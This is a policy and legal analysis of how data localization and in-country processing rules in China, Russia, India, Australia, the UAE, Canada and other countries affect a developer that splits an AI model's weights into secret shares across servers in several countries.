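### Cars, banks and taxis

Sector rules can be stricter than the general laws. In *数据出境安全评估*, a lecture on the export assessment, Hong (2022) counted banking, insurance, credit reporting and transport among the Chinese sectors with local storage rules. Some of these rules also cover processing. In a 2011 notice, China's central bank told banks to store, process and analyse in China the personal financial information they collect there, and not to send it abroad unless the law or the central bank allows it. The central bank has since issued newer data rules, so it is less certain how strictly the notice applies today. A 2016 regulation similarly requires ride-hailing platforms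 to store and use their customers' personal information and trip data on the mainland. A platform that wanted a model to answer complaints about a trip would have to run the model on the mainland, unless another law allowed an exception.

The rules for cars are newer and more detailed. Since 2021, companies in the car industry have had to keep important data in China, whether or not they are critical infrastructure operators, and pass an assessment before sending any abroad. In February 2026, eight government departments published guidelines on data exports that identify 27 categories and 51 types of important data (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils new auto data transfer rules*). The guidelines took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Mondaq.

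One kind of important data would easily reach an AI model. Companies in Beijing's free trade zone may freely send data abroad unless it is on a published list of data that need a procedure before export. The car section of that list, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025), includes video and images from outside the car that show faces, number plates or road signs. If a driver asks the car's assistant what a sign says and the car sends a picture of it to a foreign model, that picture alone can require an assessment.

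The guidelines also contain a technical duty that is harder to meet with secret sharing. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026), a system that sends car data directly abroad must keep all of its outgoing traffic for a week and samples of it for at least a month, and must support "content parsing" for inspectors. An inspector who opened the stream of shares going to Canada would find only random numbers. If the carmaker kept the streams to Canada, Germany and Japan together, the inspector could add up the shares and read the driver's prompt. This would not expose the weights.

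### A power company and a furniture maker

Suppose a provincial power company, designated by the authorities as a critical infrastructure operator, wants to answer customers' letters with a foreign developer's model that runs on three servers in Canada, Germany and Japan. The letters contain names, addresses and unpaid bills, so the law covers the prompts. No article requires the company to do its computing in China, but it needs an assessment before sending even one customer's letter abroad, unless an exemption such as the one for contracts applies. It must also show that the export is necessary for its business. The company may well need a language model, but it's hard to explain why the model has to be abroad. It may also have to pass a national security review before buying the service, and the fine for using a service without a required review is one to ten times the purchase price.

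The CAC's approval figures don't show how often it approves critical infrastructure operators or AI services. If a share of a prompt counts as data and the CAC refused, the power company could use the model only with all three servers in China. China's government could then compel all three, and so obtain every share of the weights. The CAC might instead let one server stay abroad, but that would protect the weights only if reconstructing them took all three shares. In either case, the developer might prefer not to sell to the power company.

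Suppose a furniture maker in Ningbo has 6,000 employees and 80,000 customers in China, and its staff use the same model to write emails and product descriptions. Even if their prompts mention every employee and customer over a year, that is 86,000 people. As long as the prompts contain no sensitive information and no authority has classed the company's data as important, the company needs no assessment, contract or certificate. It still has to inform people and, where the law requires it, get their consent. All three servers can stay abroad, and China's government can directly compel only operators that are Chinese companies. The law covers the prompts but doesn't dictate where the computing happens, so the second link in the chain is missing.

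If the furniture maker grows to 130,000 customers, it has to sign and file the standard contract or get certified, but the servers can stay where they are. Pasting a single sick note into a prompt could trigger the same requirement, because the rules set no minimum number of people for sensitive information. The exemption for staff management might cover the note, though.

The requirements change if the company puts the model on its website as a shopping assistant. It would then be offering generative AI to the public, so it would need a model that the CAC has on file. The developer could file its model only through a company in China. If the site had fewer than a million visitors a year and none of them typed in sensitive information, the export rules would still allow the three servers to be abroad. But the CAC would first have to accept the filing of a model whose weights it couldn't reach.

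## What do Russia's rules require?

Russia has one rule about where companies keep personal data and a newer one about where certain AI models run. The personal data rule applies to almost any company with Russian customers, but it probably lets a developer compute abroad. The AI rule requires the computing to happen in Russia, so a model that complies with it has every weight share there. However, it binds only developers who ask the state to recognise their model as Russian, which a foreign company with secret weights can't do.

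### Recording Russians' data at home first

Law 242-FZ took effect on 1 September 2015 and added a localization duty to Article 18(5) of Russia's personal data law. A company collecting the personal data of Russian citizens had to use databases in Russia to record, systematise, accumulate, store, update and retrieve it. The company could then copy the data abroad. According to *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025), a note from the Russian law firm EPAM, a company could keep a "mirror" database in another country if it performed every operation in the Russian database first and that database held at least as much data as the foreign one.

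A developer could comply with this by using a database in Russia to record a prompt from a user in Kazan, then sending shares of the prompt to servers in Canada, Germany and Japan.

Law 23-FZ reworded Article 18(5) from 1 July 2025. The article now forbids the six operations in databases outside Russia "when personal data is collected". B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025) lists the exceptions, which cover treaties and legislation, court proceedings, the work of public bodies, and journalism, so none of them fits a commercial chatbot.

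The new wording also drops the word "operator", the Russian term for the company that decides why and how to use the data. Denuo's *Tougher personal data localisation requirements from 1 July 2025* (2025) concludes that the ban now also covers processors, the firms that handle data on an operator's instructions. For a split model, those would include the companies running the three servers. EPAM adds that the law may apply to foreign firms without a Russian office if they handle citizens' data under a contract or with consent. If a share counts as personal data, a server company in Germany could break Russian law by recording shares that arrive straight from a phone in Kazan. The risk to that company is small, because Russia's administrative code has no specific fine for processors (Smakova, *From 01.07.2025 a Law Tightening the Requirements for The Localization*, 2025), so the operator would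 pay any fine.

### May copies still go abroad?

Lawyers disagreed about the new wording as soon as it appeared. Smakova reads it narrowly because Russian law treats transferring data as a separate operation, which isn't among the six in Article 18(5). On her reading, a company that has finished collecting data in a Russian database may still send them abroad. But she reports that members of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, had described the change in the press as a complete ban on sending citizens' data out of the country. EPAM saw a risk that the authorities would read it as an almost complete ban on using foreign servers and databases, including mirror copies. Denuo warned about companies that use a Russian database only as a stop on the way abroad, which is how a developer with all its weight shares abroad would use one.

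The choice of reading decides where the servers go:

- If the ban covers only collection, all three can stay abroad.
- If it also covers later copies, the foreign servers may have to erase their prompt shares after each answer.
- If it covers foreign servers altogether, it is a processing rule, and every share of the weights must move to Russia.

Later events favour the narrow reading. In July 2026 Russia amended its procedure for sending personal data abroad, which would have been pointless if Law 23-FZ had already banned the practice. That month, a year after the ban took effect, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, still described the use of a foreign AI model as a possible cross-border transfer that a company must report. They see the main localization risk in the first step, when a foreign database collects the data. They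 advise clients not to upload any personal data to AI systems, so they evidently don't regard the matter as settled.

A prompt about photosynthesis contains no personal data, though the account it comes from probably does. Developers seldom know whether a user is a Russian citizen, so a careful developer would apply the rule to everyone in Russia.

### Notices to the regulator

A company that wants to send personal data abroad must first notify Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator. If the destination is on Roskomnadzor's list of countries with adequate protection, the transfer can start immediately. Otherwise the company must wait ten business days, and it may go ahead only if Roskomnadzor doesn't object.

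Until 26 July 2026, Russia automatically treated every party to the Council of Europe's data protection convention, Convention 108, as providing adequate protection for personal data. Law 265-FZ, which took effect that day, ended this and left the decision to the regulator, Roskomnadzor, alone. According to *Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia* (Kurbanov and Mikheeva, 2026), nothing has changed in practice yet, because all the parties are still on the list of adequate countries.

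Suppose a Russian company uses the model on servers in Canada, Germany and Japan. Germany is a party to the convention, so the company can send Germany its share as soon as it has filed its notice. If Roskomnadzor took Germany off the list, the company would probably have to stop sending that share, file again and wait. Canada and Japan could keep receiving their shares, but the three-server method needs all three results, so the model would be unavailable for at least two weeks. Roskomnadzor can remove any of the three countries without going back to parliament. It can't order the servers into Russia this way, but a developer with impatient customers might well move them there.

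### What happens to companies that refuse

The best-known enforcement case is LinkedIn's. In August 2016 a Moscow court found that the company had broken the localization rule, and after LinkedIn lost its appeal in November, Roskomnadzor told Russian internet providers to block the site. In August 2021 a Moscow court fined Facebook 15 million roubles and Twitter 17 million for failing to store Russians' data in Russia.

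These sums are close to the maximum, which is 6 million roubles for a first offence and 18 million for a repeated one. EPAM thinks the authorities might also treat the unlawful use of a foreign database as a data breach, for which fines can depend on turnover.

A developer with all its servers abroad can lose its Russian customers and some money if it refuses to comply, but not its weights. If it complies by moving all three servers to Russia, the government can compel all three operators to hand over their shares of the weights. Russia's security service can already demand encryption keys from messaging services.

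### The AI law of 2026

President Putin signed Law 243-FZ, Russia's first law devoted to AI, on 26 July 2026. It covers large foundation models, which it defines as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Parts of it took effect on 1 September, but the rules on model status start on 1 March 2027.

To get "sovereign" or "national" status, a model must process users' requests and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian legal entities. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) translates the processing requirement as covering "responses to user requests", but under either wording every share of the model's weights ends up in Russia.

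Thotahewage and Tarasenko compare this condition with the personal data rule. The last row of the table applies both to the three servers.

| | Personal data rule | Condition for sovereign or national status |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Personal data of Russian citizens | Any data, from any user |
| What must be in Russia | The database that collects the data | The data centres that process requests and store data |
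| Who must own it | Anyone | A Russian legal entity |
| Where the three servers may stand | Anywhere, on the narrow reading | All in Russia |

The developer must also be Russian, meaning that the state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must control more than 50% of its votes, according to both Pepeliaev Group and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko put the threshold at 50% or more, which would allow a venture split equally with a foreign partner, but the stricter figure has more support.

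Denuo expects the control test to allow joint ventures in which a foreign company holds a minority stake. Such a venture still couldn't obtain the status for its foreign partner's secret model. A sovereign model must be Russian from the start, including its initial weights. A national model may contain foreign components, including other models, but only under an open-source licence. A foreign developer's weights can therefore enter a national model only after the developer has published them, and splitting published weights into shares can't keep them secret.

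The condition therefore applies to Russian companies, mainly those with large models. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe. The newspaper found that every major Russian model it tried, except Sberbank's GigaChat, builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex says in its documentation that it began training its Alice model from Qwen's weights. That would disqualify Alice as a sovereign model, but it could still be a national one.

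These companies lose little by keeping all their shares in Russia, because the government that gains access is their own. They lose the option of placing shares abroad to protect against that government, but probably few of them have considered this.

### The ban that parliament dropped

Russia's digital ministry proposed a much broader rule on 18 March 2026, when it published a draft AI law for consultation. The draft included a data localization requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026), and a ban on cross-border AI solutions, meaning services that reach Russian users from abroad. Parliament took up a rewritten bill in June and adopted it in July without the ban. Denuo confirms that the ban was removed, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko state that the law doesn't prohibit foreign models.

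Some headlines still suggest a ban, but *Никаких ChatGPT, Grok и Gemini* (2026), a September article whose title means "No ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini", describes a working draft, still undecided, about which Russian model certain institutions should prefer. A ban could still return in another bill, since the law firm Firm.One, in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), listed the March draft in July among the federal laws still in preparation.

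The American companies with the most valuable secret weights mostly don't face this question because their own policies restrict access from Russia. НСН's *В России объяснили, кому выгодна полная блокировка ChatGPT и Claude* reported that people there can't use ChatGPT or Claude without a workaround such as a VPN, which hides the user's location.

### Uses reserved for Russian models

From 1 March 2027 the government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the bill's explanatory note gives government information systems as the example. By late November 2026 the government was considering a wider list. SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026) reports that Maksut Shadaev, the digital minister, named education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure,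 and called the question one of the most disputed. His ministry wants Russian models to be compulsory in these areas, with some exceptions. An institution that uses a sovereign model could also run an open foreign one.

The September draft would have gone further by making these institutions choose a sovereign model over a national one unless the sovereign model cost more than 1.5 times as much. If a national model cost a hospital 10 million roubles a year, the hospital would have had to take a sovereign model at 14 million but not one at 16 million.

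The secondary rules, which the ministry wants in force on 1 March, are also still drafts. CNews describes the package in *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026). The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test each model. The ministry would then check the documents and send the application to the security agencies for approval, and a government commission would decide.

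Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* reports that a draft decree published on 27 November would require the developer to prove to the institute that it uses Russian data centres, disclose the model's architecture and components, and let the institute send the model any number of queries on any subject. The reported requirements don't include handing over the weights. Each computing cluster would also have to reach at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second) for a national model and four for a sovereign one. If this minimum applies to the clusters that run the model for users as well as those that train it, a Russian developer that split its weights among three independent operators would need three such clusters.

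The ministry estimates that the decree could affect 1,490 developers, the number of owners of Russian software with AI features in its register. That seems far too high for a rule about models with a billion parameters. Shadaev himself expects at least two sovereign models and a somewhat larger number of national ones in the spring.

One clause of the law could still bring a foreign model's weights into Russia. If the government reserves a field for Russian models, institutions in that field may keep using other models until 1 September 2032, but only if they were already using them on 1 March 2027 and the data are processed and stored in Russia. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) describes the same condition.

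Suppose a hospital in Yekaterinburg summarises patients' notes with a closed foreign model whose weights are split among servers in three other countries. On the narrow reading of the personal data rule, this is lawful today as long as a Russian database records the notes first and the hospital notifies Roskomnadzor. If the government reserves healthcare, the developer must either move all three servers to Russia or lose the hospital as a customer. If it moved them, it could keep the hospital's business for at most five and a half more years before the hospital had to switch to a Russian model. Russia's government could rebuild the weights at any time in those years and keep them afterwards.

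## What do India's rules require?

No general Indian law requires companies to process data in India. The central bank makes payment companies store their data there but lets them process it abroad. India's new data protection act will let personal data leave the country unless the government restricts the transfer. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer models that run only on servers in India, mainly for banks, insurers and public bodies.

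### Payment data may leave for a day

On 6 April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. It wanted "unfettered access" to the data for supervision, according to Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India*. The directive did not make clear whether card networks could still process Indian payments in foreign data centres. The central bank clarified this in June 2019 in a list of questions and answers, *Storage of Payment System Data* (The Week, 2019).

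A company may process a payment abroad, but it must delete the data there and bring them back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. If a foreign data centre handles a payment at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data must be deleted there by 6 p.m. on Saturday, because the weekend doesn't extend the deadline. Any later step performed abroad, such as settlement between banks, must happen in near real time.

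The rule binds every authorised payment operator and every bank in India. It covers customers' names and phone numbers, account details, PINs and one-time passwords, and the amount and time of each transaction. It also applies to transactions that pass through contractors, and the operator is responsible if a contractor keeps data abroad. A company that ran a language model as part of a bank's payment service would probably count as a contractor.

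There are a few exceptions:

- If a payment crosses the border, a copy of its domestic part may stay abroad.
- Foreign banks that already had permission to store banking data abroad may continue, but not for domestic payments.
- A company may share data with a foreign regulator if the Reserve Bank approves.

Companies had also asked to keep foreign copies until customers could no longer dispute a payment, but the Reserve Bank refused. Companies must delete the data on time and fetch them again from India if a dispute arises.

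### A bank's payment query on three servers

Suppose a bank in Pune uses a model on three servers, in Canada, Germany and Japan, to check each payment for fraud before it goes through. The bank records the payment in its own database in India, splits the details into shares and sends them to the servers, which return shares of a risk score. The bank adds these up and stores the score in India. The check is part of processing the payment, so the bank is allowed to do it abroad.

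In the earlier example, server A in Canada held the prompt shares 20 and 30 and the weight shares 12 and 58. It now has a day to delete the prompt shares, but it can keep the weight shares because a model's weights aren't payment data. India's government can order the bank to open its database, but it has no direct power over the three operators unless they are Indian companies. The weights are as safe from the government as they were before the bank became a customer.

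The operators have to delete their shares of the intermediate results and the score as well as those of the prompt, and a routine backup could preserve any of these past the deadline. The bank needs a report from an approved auditor that covers storage and backups, among other things. An auditor who opened a file on server A would see random numbers and couldn't tell whether they were shares of a weight, which may stay, or of a payment, which may not. The operators would have to keep the two apart, and the auditor would have to check the software that does so.

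Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot why a payment failed three weeks ago, long after the 24 hours following that payment have ended. The Reserve Bank's answers have a separate rule for chargebacks and similar follow-up work, under which companies may fetch the data from India at any time. This suggests the bank may send the question abroad, but the answers set no deadline for deleting this second copy of the data. A cautious bank would have the servers erase their shares as soon as they replied.

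A storage rule can still lead a bank to run its model in India when the model needs a customer's history. To compare a new payment with the customer's last 500, the foreign servers need shares of all 501. They can't keep the shares of past payments for more than a day, so the bank has to send them again for the next check. Payment companies complained that the directive would hurt their global fraud-detection systems, according to The Business Standard's *India c.bank lifts curbs on AmEx after compliance on data rules*. For this kind of work, it may be cheaper to run the model beside the database, which would put all three servers in India even though no rule requires it.

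### The card networks that broke the rule

The Reserve Bank enforced its directive in 2021 by barring American Express and Diners Club from taking new Indian customers from 1 May. It did the same to Mastercard in July. All three could keep serving existing customers, according to The Paypers' *India lifts restrictions on American Express*.

The Reserve Bank of India lifted each ban once it was satisfied that the network complied. Diners Club's ban lasted about six months, until 9 November 2021, according to the bank's *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd* (2021). Mastercard's lasted eleven months and American Express's almost sixteen. American Express attributed the end of its ban to "significant local investments" in technology and infrastructure.

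The Reserve Bank punished the networks over data storage, not for computing abroad, which it allows in its own answers. But a bank that sends payment data to foreign servers depends on other companies to delete it on time, and the bans show how severe the penalty for a failure could be. If the servers are in India, the bank has no foreign copies to delete.

### The data protection act and its 2025 rules

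India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in August 2023. Its detailed rules followed on 13 November 2025, but the parts about sending data abroad don't take effect until 13 May 2027. Until then, a 2011 rule governs exports of sensitive personal data. According to Mondaq's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Under India's DPDP Act* (2026), the 2011 rule allows these exports if the recipient protects the data equally well and either a contract makes the transfer necessary or the person consents. A developer with servers abroad can meet those conditions.

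The new Act also applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in India, so it covers a chatbot offered there even if all its servers are in Canada. It calls the company that decides why and how to use personal data a *data fiduciary*. From May 2027, a data fiduciary may send personal data to any country by default, but the government can restrict this in three ways.

| Provision | What the government may do | What that would mean for the three servers |
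|---|---|---|
| Section 16 of the Act | Restrict transfers to a country it names | A server in that country would have to move, but not necessarily to India |
| Rule 15 | Set conditions on making data available to a foreign state or a body it controls | Depends on the conditions |
| Rule 13(4) | Forbid large or sensitive data users to send specified data abroad | All three would have to be in India |

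India's rules could also require localization for *significant data fiduciaries*, which the government selects by criteria such as the amount and sensitivity of their data and the risk to sovereignty, electoral democracy or public order. The operator of a popular chatbot could well qualify. A government committee would recommend which data to specify, and those data could then not leave India. They would therefore have to be processed there, so if a share of a prompt counts as the data, every share of the weights would end up in India.

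Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), the ban also covers "traffic data", the records of how the personal data travel. This might stop the arrangement even if a developer successfully argued that a single random-looking share isn't personal data, because a foreign server that receives the share also gets the request's arrival time and often its origin.

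If the government specified only medical records and designated only a hospital chain, the developer could limit its exposure by giving the hospitals a smaller model and keeping its best one abroad.

Rule 15 addresses the fear that a foreign government will read Indians' data. Splitting a prompt is a good defence against that, because a government that seized one server couldn't read the prompt. An American cloud company's server in Mumbai is within India's reach, but an American order to the company might reach it too. Mondaq advises companies to look at where a contractor is incorporated and which foreign laws bind it, as well as where its servers are. The Indian government could therefore write conditions that favour split prompts over whole prompts on a foreign company's machines in India, though nothing suggests it has considered this.

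### No localization order so far

By September 2026 the government had named no countries under section 16 and no data under Rule 13(4), according to Mondaq. A 2026 order under the Act deals with consent and audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). AZB & Partners' *Data Protection Leader* (2026), a profile of the law from 27 November, still says only that the government may require specified data to be kept in India.

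The dates could change. In January 2026 the ministry proposed giving significant data fiduciaries twelve months to comply instead of eighteen. It had not adopted the change by early October, according to Maheshwari & Co.'s *DPDP Act & DPDP Rules, 2025 Compliance Checklist For Indian Companies* (2026). Twelve months have now passed since the rules were published. The phase that began on 13 November 2026 concerns only consent managers, companies that help people control who may use their data.

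The Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose penalties, had no chairperson or members on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The government could still order localization under Rule 13(4) while the board is empty, but the order would be harder to enforce.

From May 2027, every data fiduciary must keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, and in an example in the rules, a company's cloud provider keeps them too. This is in tension with the payment rule, under which a foreign server that checks a payment for the bank in Pune must delete the data within a day. The bank could probably satisfy both rules by keeping the year's records in India, since the Act preserves stricter sector limits on transfers.

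Outside the payments sector, the three operators might have to keep their shares of users' prompts for a year. That wouldn't endanger the weights, but if two shares are enough to reconstruct a prompt, anyone who obtained two operators' files could read a year of prompts.

Sector regulators other than the Reserve Bank also keep their powers. According to AZB & Partners, the rules of the securities, insurance and telecoms regulators will continue to apply alongside the Act. An insurer or stockbroker therefore can't conclude from the Act alone that it may send prompts abroad.

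### Models that run only in Mumbai and Hyderabad

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that gives companies access to AI models from several developers. Earlier in 2026, Amazon offered three of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) to Bedrock customers in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Customers reached the models through global routing, which draws on Amazon's capacity around the world, according to AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic later announced an option that processes requests only on servers in India. By October, Shivam reported, these requests could move between the Mumbai and Hyderabad data centres but not leave the country.

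OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna models became available on the same terms on 18 August 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) recommends the option to customers with "regulatory requirements of in-country inferencing" but doesn't name any such requirement. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* cautions that using the option doesn't by itself make a company compliant with India's rules.

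OpenAI and Anthropic attribute the demand for local inference to regulated customers. In an Amazon release, OpenAI's head of enterprise sales in India called local inference a key part of adopting AI with confidence for many organisations, especially in regulated sectors. In NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*, Anthropic names banks, insurers, telecoms companies and government agencies. It also says that many of its projects with state governments and public health programmes involve personal data that "cannot leave the country", but it cites no law. The restriction could equally come from a statute, a contract or an official's instruction.

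These companies are selling the service, so they have reason to make the need sound urgent. Some customers may also care more about speed, since software that calls a model many times to finish one task loses time whenever a request crosses an ocean. But as Shivam points out, a provider that runs a model only in India can't send requests to spare machines elsewhere. Amazon and the developers would be unlikely to accept that limit unless customers wanted the service.

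Nothing published suggests that Bedrock runs models on weight shares. If it did, the promise to compute only in India would have the same effect as a law requiring local processing. India's government, which has its own interception and decryption powers, could then compel every operator.

The bank and the developer also face different risks. The bank in Pune could lawfully use servers in Canada, Germany and Japan, but it would be responsible if one of them kept payment data too long. Servers in India would remove that risk, and if India's government took the weights, the developer would bear the loss, not the bank. The bank has little reason to accept extra paperwork to protect the developer's model, and it can buy from a competitor that doesn't ask it to. Regulators can therefore draw weights into the country by making foreign processing risky for the companies they supervise.

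A developer can still choose which models to place in India, and it can serve customers from abroad if they don't insist on Indian servers. Amazon describes Terra as a balanced general-purpose model and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient, so these may not be the weights OpenAI would most fear losing. If a law required all prompts to be processed in India, the developer would lose these choices and have to either bring its best model into the country or withhold it from everyone there.

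## Which other countries and sectors require processing at home?

Outside China, Russia and India, most rules that explicitly require local processing apply to one kind of customer, such as a health record system, a government department or a bank. A developer with weight shares in Canada, Germany and Japan can usually serve other customers in a country with such a rule without moving any servers. To serve a customer the rule covers, it has to hold all three shares in that country.

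The table sorts the main rules by sector. Most of the government and finance entries come from Geist's summary of the American government's 2026 report on trade barriers. The government compiles that report to complain about such rules, so it may overstate how strict some of them are. The entry for New Brunswick, a Canadian province, comes from Del Giovane and colleagues.

| Sector | Country and data | What must happen at home | Limits on who runs the servers |
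|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Australia: national patient records | Holding, processing and handling | None in this provision |
| Health | UAE: data on care given there | Storing, processing and generating, with exceptions | None in this provision |
| Health | New Brunswick: public bodies' patient data | Storage and access (anywhere in Canada), with exceptions | None in this provision |
| Government | Canada (proposal): federal cloud purchases | Processing, transmitting and storing | No provider under foreign laws that allow access without Canada's consent |
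| Government | Hungary: state and local bodies | Processing | None reported |
| Government | Indonesia: public bodies and parties they appoint | Processing and storing | None reported |
| Government | South Korea: certified cloud services | Running the cloud systems, with staff in Korea | No foreign provider has passed the middle tier |
| Government | Panama: sensitive government data | Running the cloud service | None reported |
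| Finance | Pakistan: core banking and digital lenders | Any cloud computing they use | None reported |
| Finance | Turkey: certain financial work | All of it, without any cloud service | Probably the bank itself |

### A hospital tool in Australia

Australia keeps patients' records in a national system called My Health Record. Section 77 of the My Health Records Act, as in force on 1 July 2026, forbids certain organisations to hold the records abroad, to "process or handle" information relating to them abroad, or to "cause or permit" anyone else to do so (Australian Government, 2026). The ban applies to the System Operator, which runs the system, and to registered repository operators, portal operators and contracted service providers. Breaking it is a crime with a penalty of up to five years in prison.

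Suppose a software company in Brisbane, registered as a contracted service provider, sells hospitals a tool that reads a patient's national record and warns about medicines that shouldn't be taken together. The company wants to use a model whose weights are split among servers in Canada, Germany and Japan. The tool would cut the record into shares and send them to these servers, and each server would multiply them by its weight shares. The company would then be causing other people to process the information outside Australia.

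Only the System Operator may use the Act's exception for information that is neither personal nor identifying, so the Brisbane company couldn't rely on it, even though a random-looking share might seem to qualify. The company would have to argue that a share isn't information relating to the record, and a prison term would be possible if the court disagreed.

So the three servers would have to be in Australia, perhaps in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Section 77 doesn't restrict the operators' nationality, so the developer could choose an American, a German and a Japanese company. This protects the weights from the operators' home governments, since an American order would reach only one of the three servers. But Australia's government could compel all three operators, however many shares are needed to reconstruct the weights.

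Section 77 doesn't list hospitals or clinics among the organisations it covers. A doctor can copy a test result from the national system into the clinic's own files, and section 77 doesn't stop her from later pasting it into a model hosted abroad, unless the clinic is also registered as a repository operator. Other privacy law still applies. So the same blood test could go abroad from a clinic's files but not from the Brisbane company's tool.

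### Exceptions in the Emirates

The UAE government's *Federal Law No. (2) of 2019* (2019) restricts a longer list of activities. Under Article 13, data on health services provided in the country may be "stored, processed, generated or transferred" abroad only in cases that the health authorities have approved. A model's answer is new data, so if the three foreign servers produced shares of a diagnosis for a patient in Dubai, the authorities could argue that the diagnosis was generated abroad. The developer could reply that it was generated in Dubai, when a device there added up the shares. But the servers would still have processed the patient's symptoms abroad, which Article 13 also restricts.

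In 2021 the health ministry approved ten exceptions. They include reports on the safety of medicines, scientific research, insurance claims and wearable health monitors, according to the U.S.-UAE Business Council's *Department of Health- Abu Dhabi Clarifies Cross-Border Health Data Laws*. Some have conditions. Simmons & Simmons' *UAE Health Data Law update* says the insurance exception doesn't cover data that identify a patient. An insurer in Dubai could probably process claims without names on servers in three countries, but the clinic that treated the patients could not.

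Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, went further. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2022), its standards required licensed health organisations to disconnect any cloud service that processed health data, and barred them from sharing even de-identified data with third parties without permission. The 2024 version allows cloud services that store and process the data inside the UAE. The change loosened the rules for hospitals, but it also gives a developer a new group of customers who would want every weight share in the Emirates.

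### Canada's plan for government cloud services

Shared Services Canada, which runs computing for federal departments, has proposed requiring cloud companies that sell to the government to process, transmit and store all of its data only in Canada. The proposal would also bar companies from controlling the service if they are subject to foreign laws that allow access to the data without Canada's prior written consent. Geist calls the plan a direct response to the CLOUD Act.

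Suppose a department in Ottawa wants a model to draft replies to letters from the public. Because of the word "process", all three servers have to be in Canada, and "transmit" also covers the lines between them. In the three-server example, each server passed a masked result (50, 99 or 36) to its neighbour before the model's next layer. If shares count as government data, these messages would have to travel from Toronto to Vancouver without passing through the United States.

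The condition on control limits who may run the servers. An American cloud company couldn't run a server, even in a Toronto data centre that never sends data out. Companies from other countries whose governments have similar powers over their own firms would be excluded too, so the developer would probably end up with three Canadian operators.

The Canadian proposal makes it harder for the United States to obtain the weights than the Australian rule does, because an American order reaches none of the servers, compared with one in the Australian arrangement. Canada's government can compel all three operators, just as Australia's can in its arrangement. If the developer is American, it may not be able to administer the servers itself, since the CLOUD Act covers it too. Splitting the weights would still be useful in that case because no single Canadian operator could copy the model, although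 the Canadian government, which is also the customer, could.

The proposal covers only what the federal government buys, so a Canadian bank could keep using a model on servers abroad. The province of Alberta's tender for its own computing goes further. It requires a minimum level of Canadian ownership and excludes providers subject to the CLOUD Act or similar foreign laws.

### When the customer may not use a cloud at all

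Turkey has barred public institutions from using cloud services since July 2019, and its central bank bars them for certain financial work. If a Turkish ministry therefore has to run a model on its own machines, the developer loses more protection than it would under a processing rule, because the ministry would run all three servers and hold all three shares, 12, 58 and 68. The ministry could then rebuild the weights without a court order, and the developer would have only a contract to prevent it.

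South Korea lets government bodies use cloud providers that it has certified. Certification requires a provider to keep its cloud systems and operating staff in Korea and to use Korean encryption algorithms. No foreign provider has been certified at the middle tier or higher. A separate law keeps foreign cloud providers away from work on "national core technology", so a Korean manufacturer couldn't ask a model running on an American company's servers about such technology, even if the servers were in Seoul.

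### One government or several

The permitted area in Hungary depends on the type of organisation. State and local bodies may process data only in systems operated in Hungary, but organisations that provide critical services such as energy, transport, agriculture or health may host their systems in other EU member states.

Suppose a town council and a power company in Hungary both want the same model, with a reconstruction threshold of two. The developer has to put all three of the council's servers in Hungary, so the Hungarian government can get every share. For the power company, the developer can put one server each in Hungary, Austria and Finland, each run by a company from that country. Each government can then compel only one operator, and one server's shares don't reveal the weights.

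Under a rule that keeps data in the EU, the developer can therefore still spread the shares among up to 27 countries. The EU mostly leaves searches and seizures to national authorities. However, EU countries carry out one another's court orders much more readily than Canada or Japan would. A developer worried about this could raise the threshold to three, so that all three governments would have to cooperate, but the model would run more slowly.

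The same reasoning applies to ownership rules. Under France's SecNumCloud certification, providers that handle sensitive government data must be at least 61% EU-owned and immune from non-EU laws. If the servers can be elsewhere in the EU, a French, a German and a Dutch company could each run one. As under the Canadian proposal, American orders could not reach the operators, but the operators also would not all be subject to one government. France is also pushing for stricter sovereignty conditions in a planned EU-wide cloud certificate, which parts of the public sector may have to use.

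A 2018 EU regulation also forbids member states to require localization of non-personal data within the Union, according to Del Giovane and colleagues, but it requires companies to keep the data accessible to the authorities. New Brunswick lets its public bodies keep health data anywhere in Canada, but spreading the servers over three provinces would not help in the same way, because the federal government would still have power over all three operators.

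### Laws that stop at storage or access

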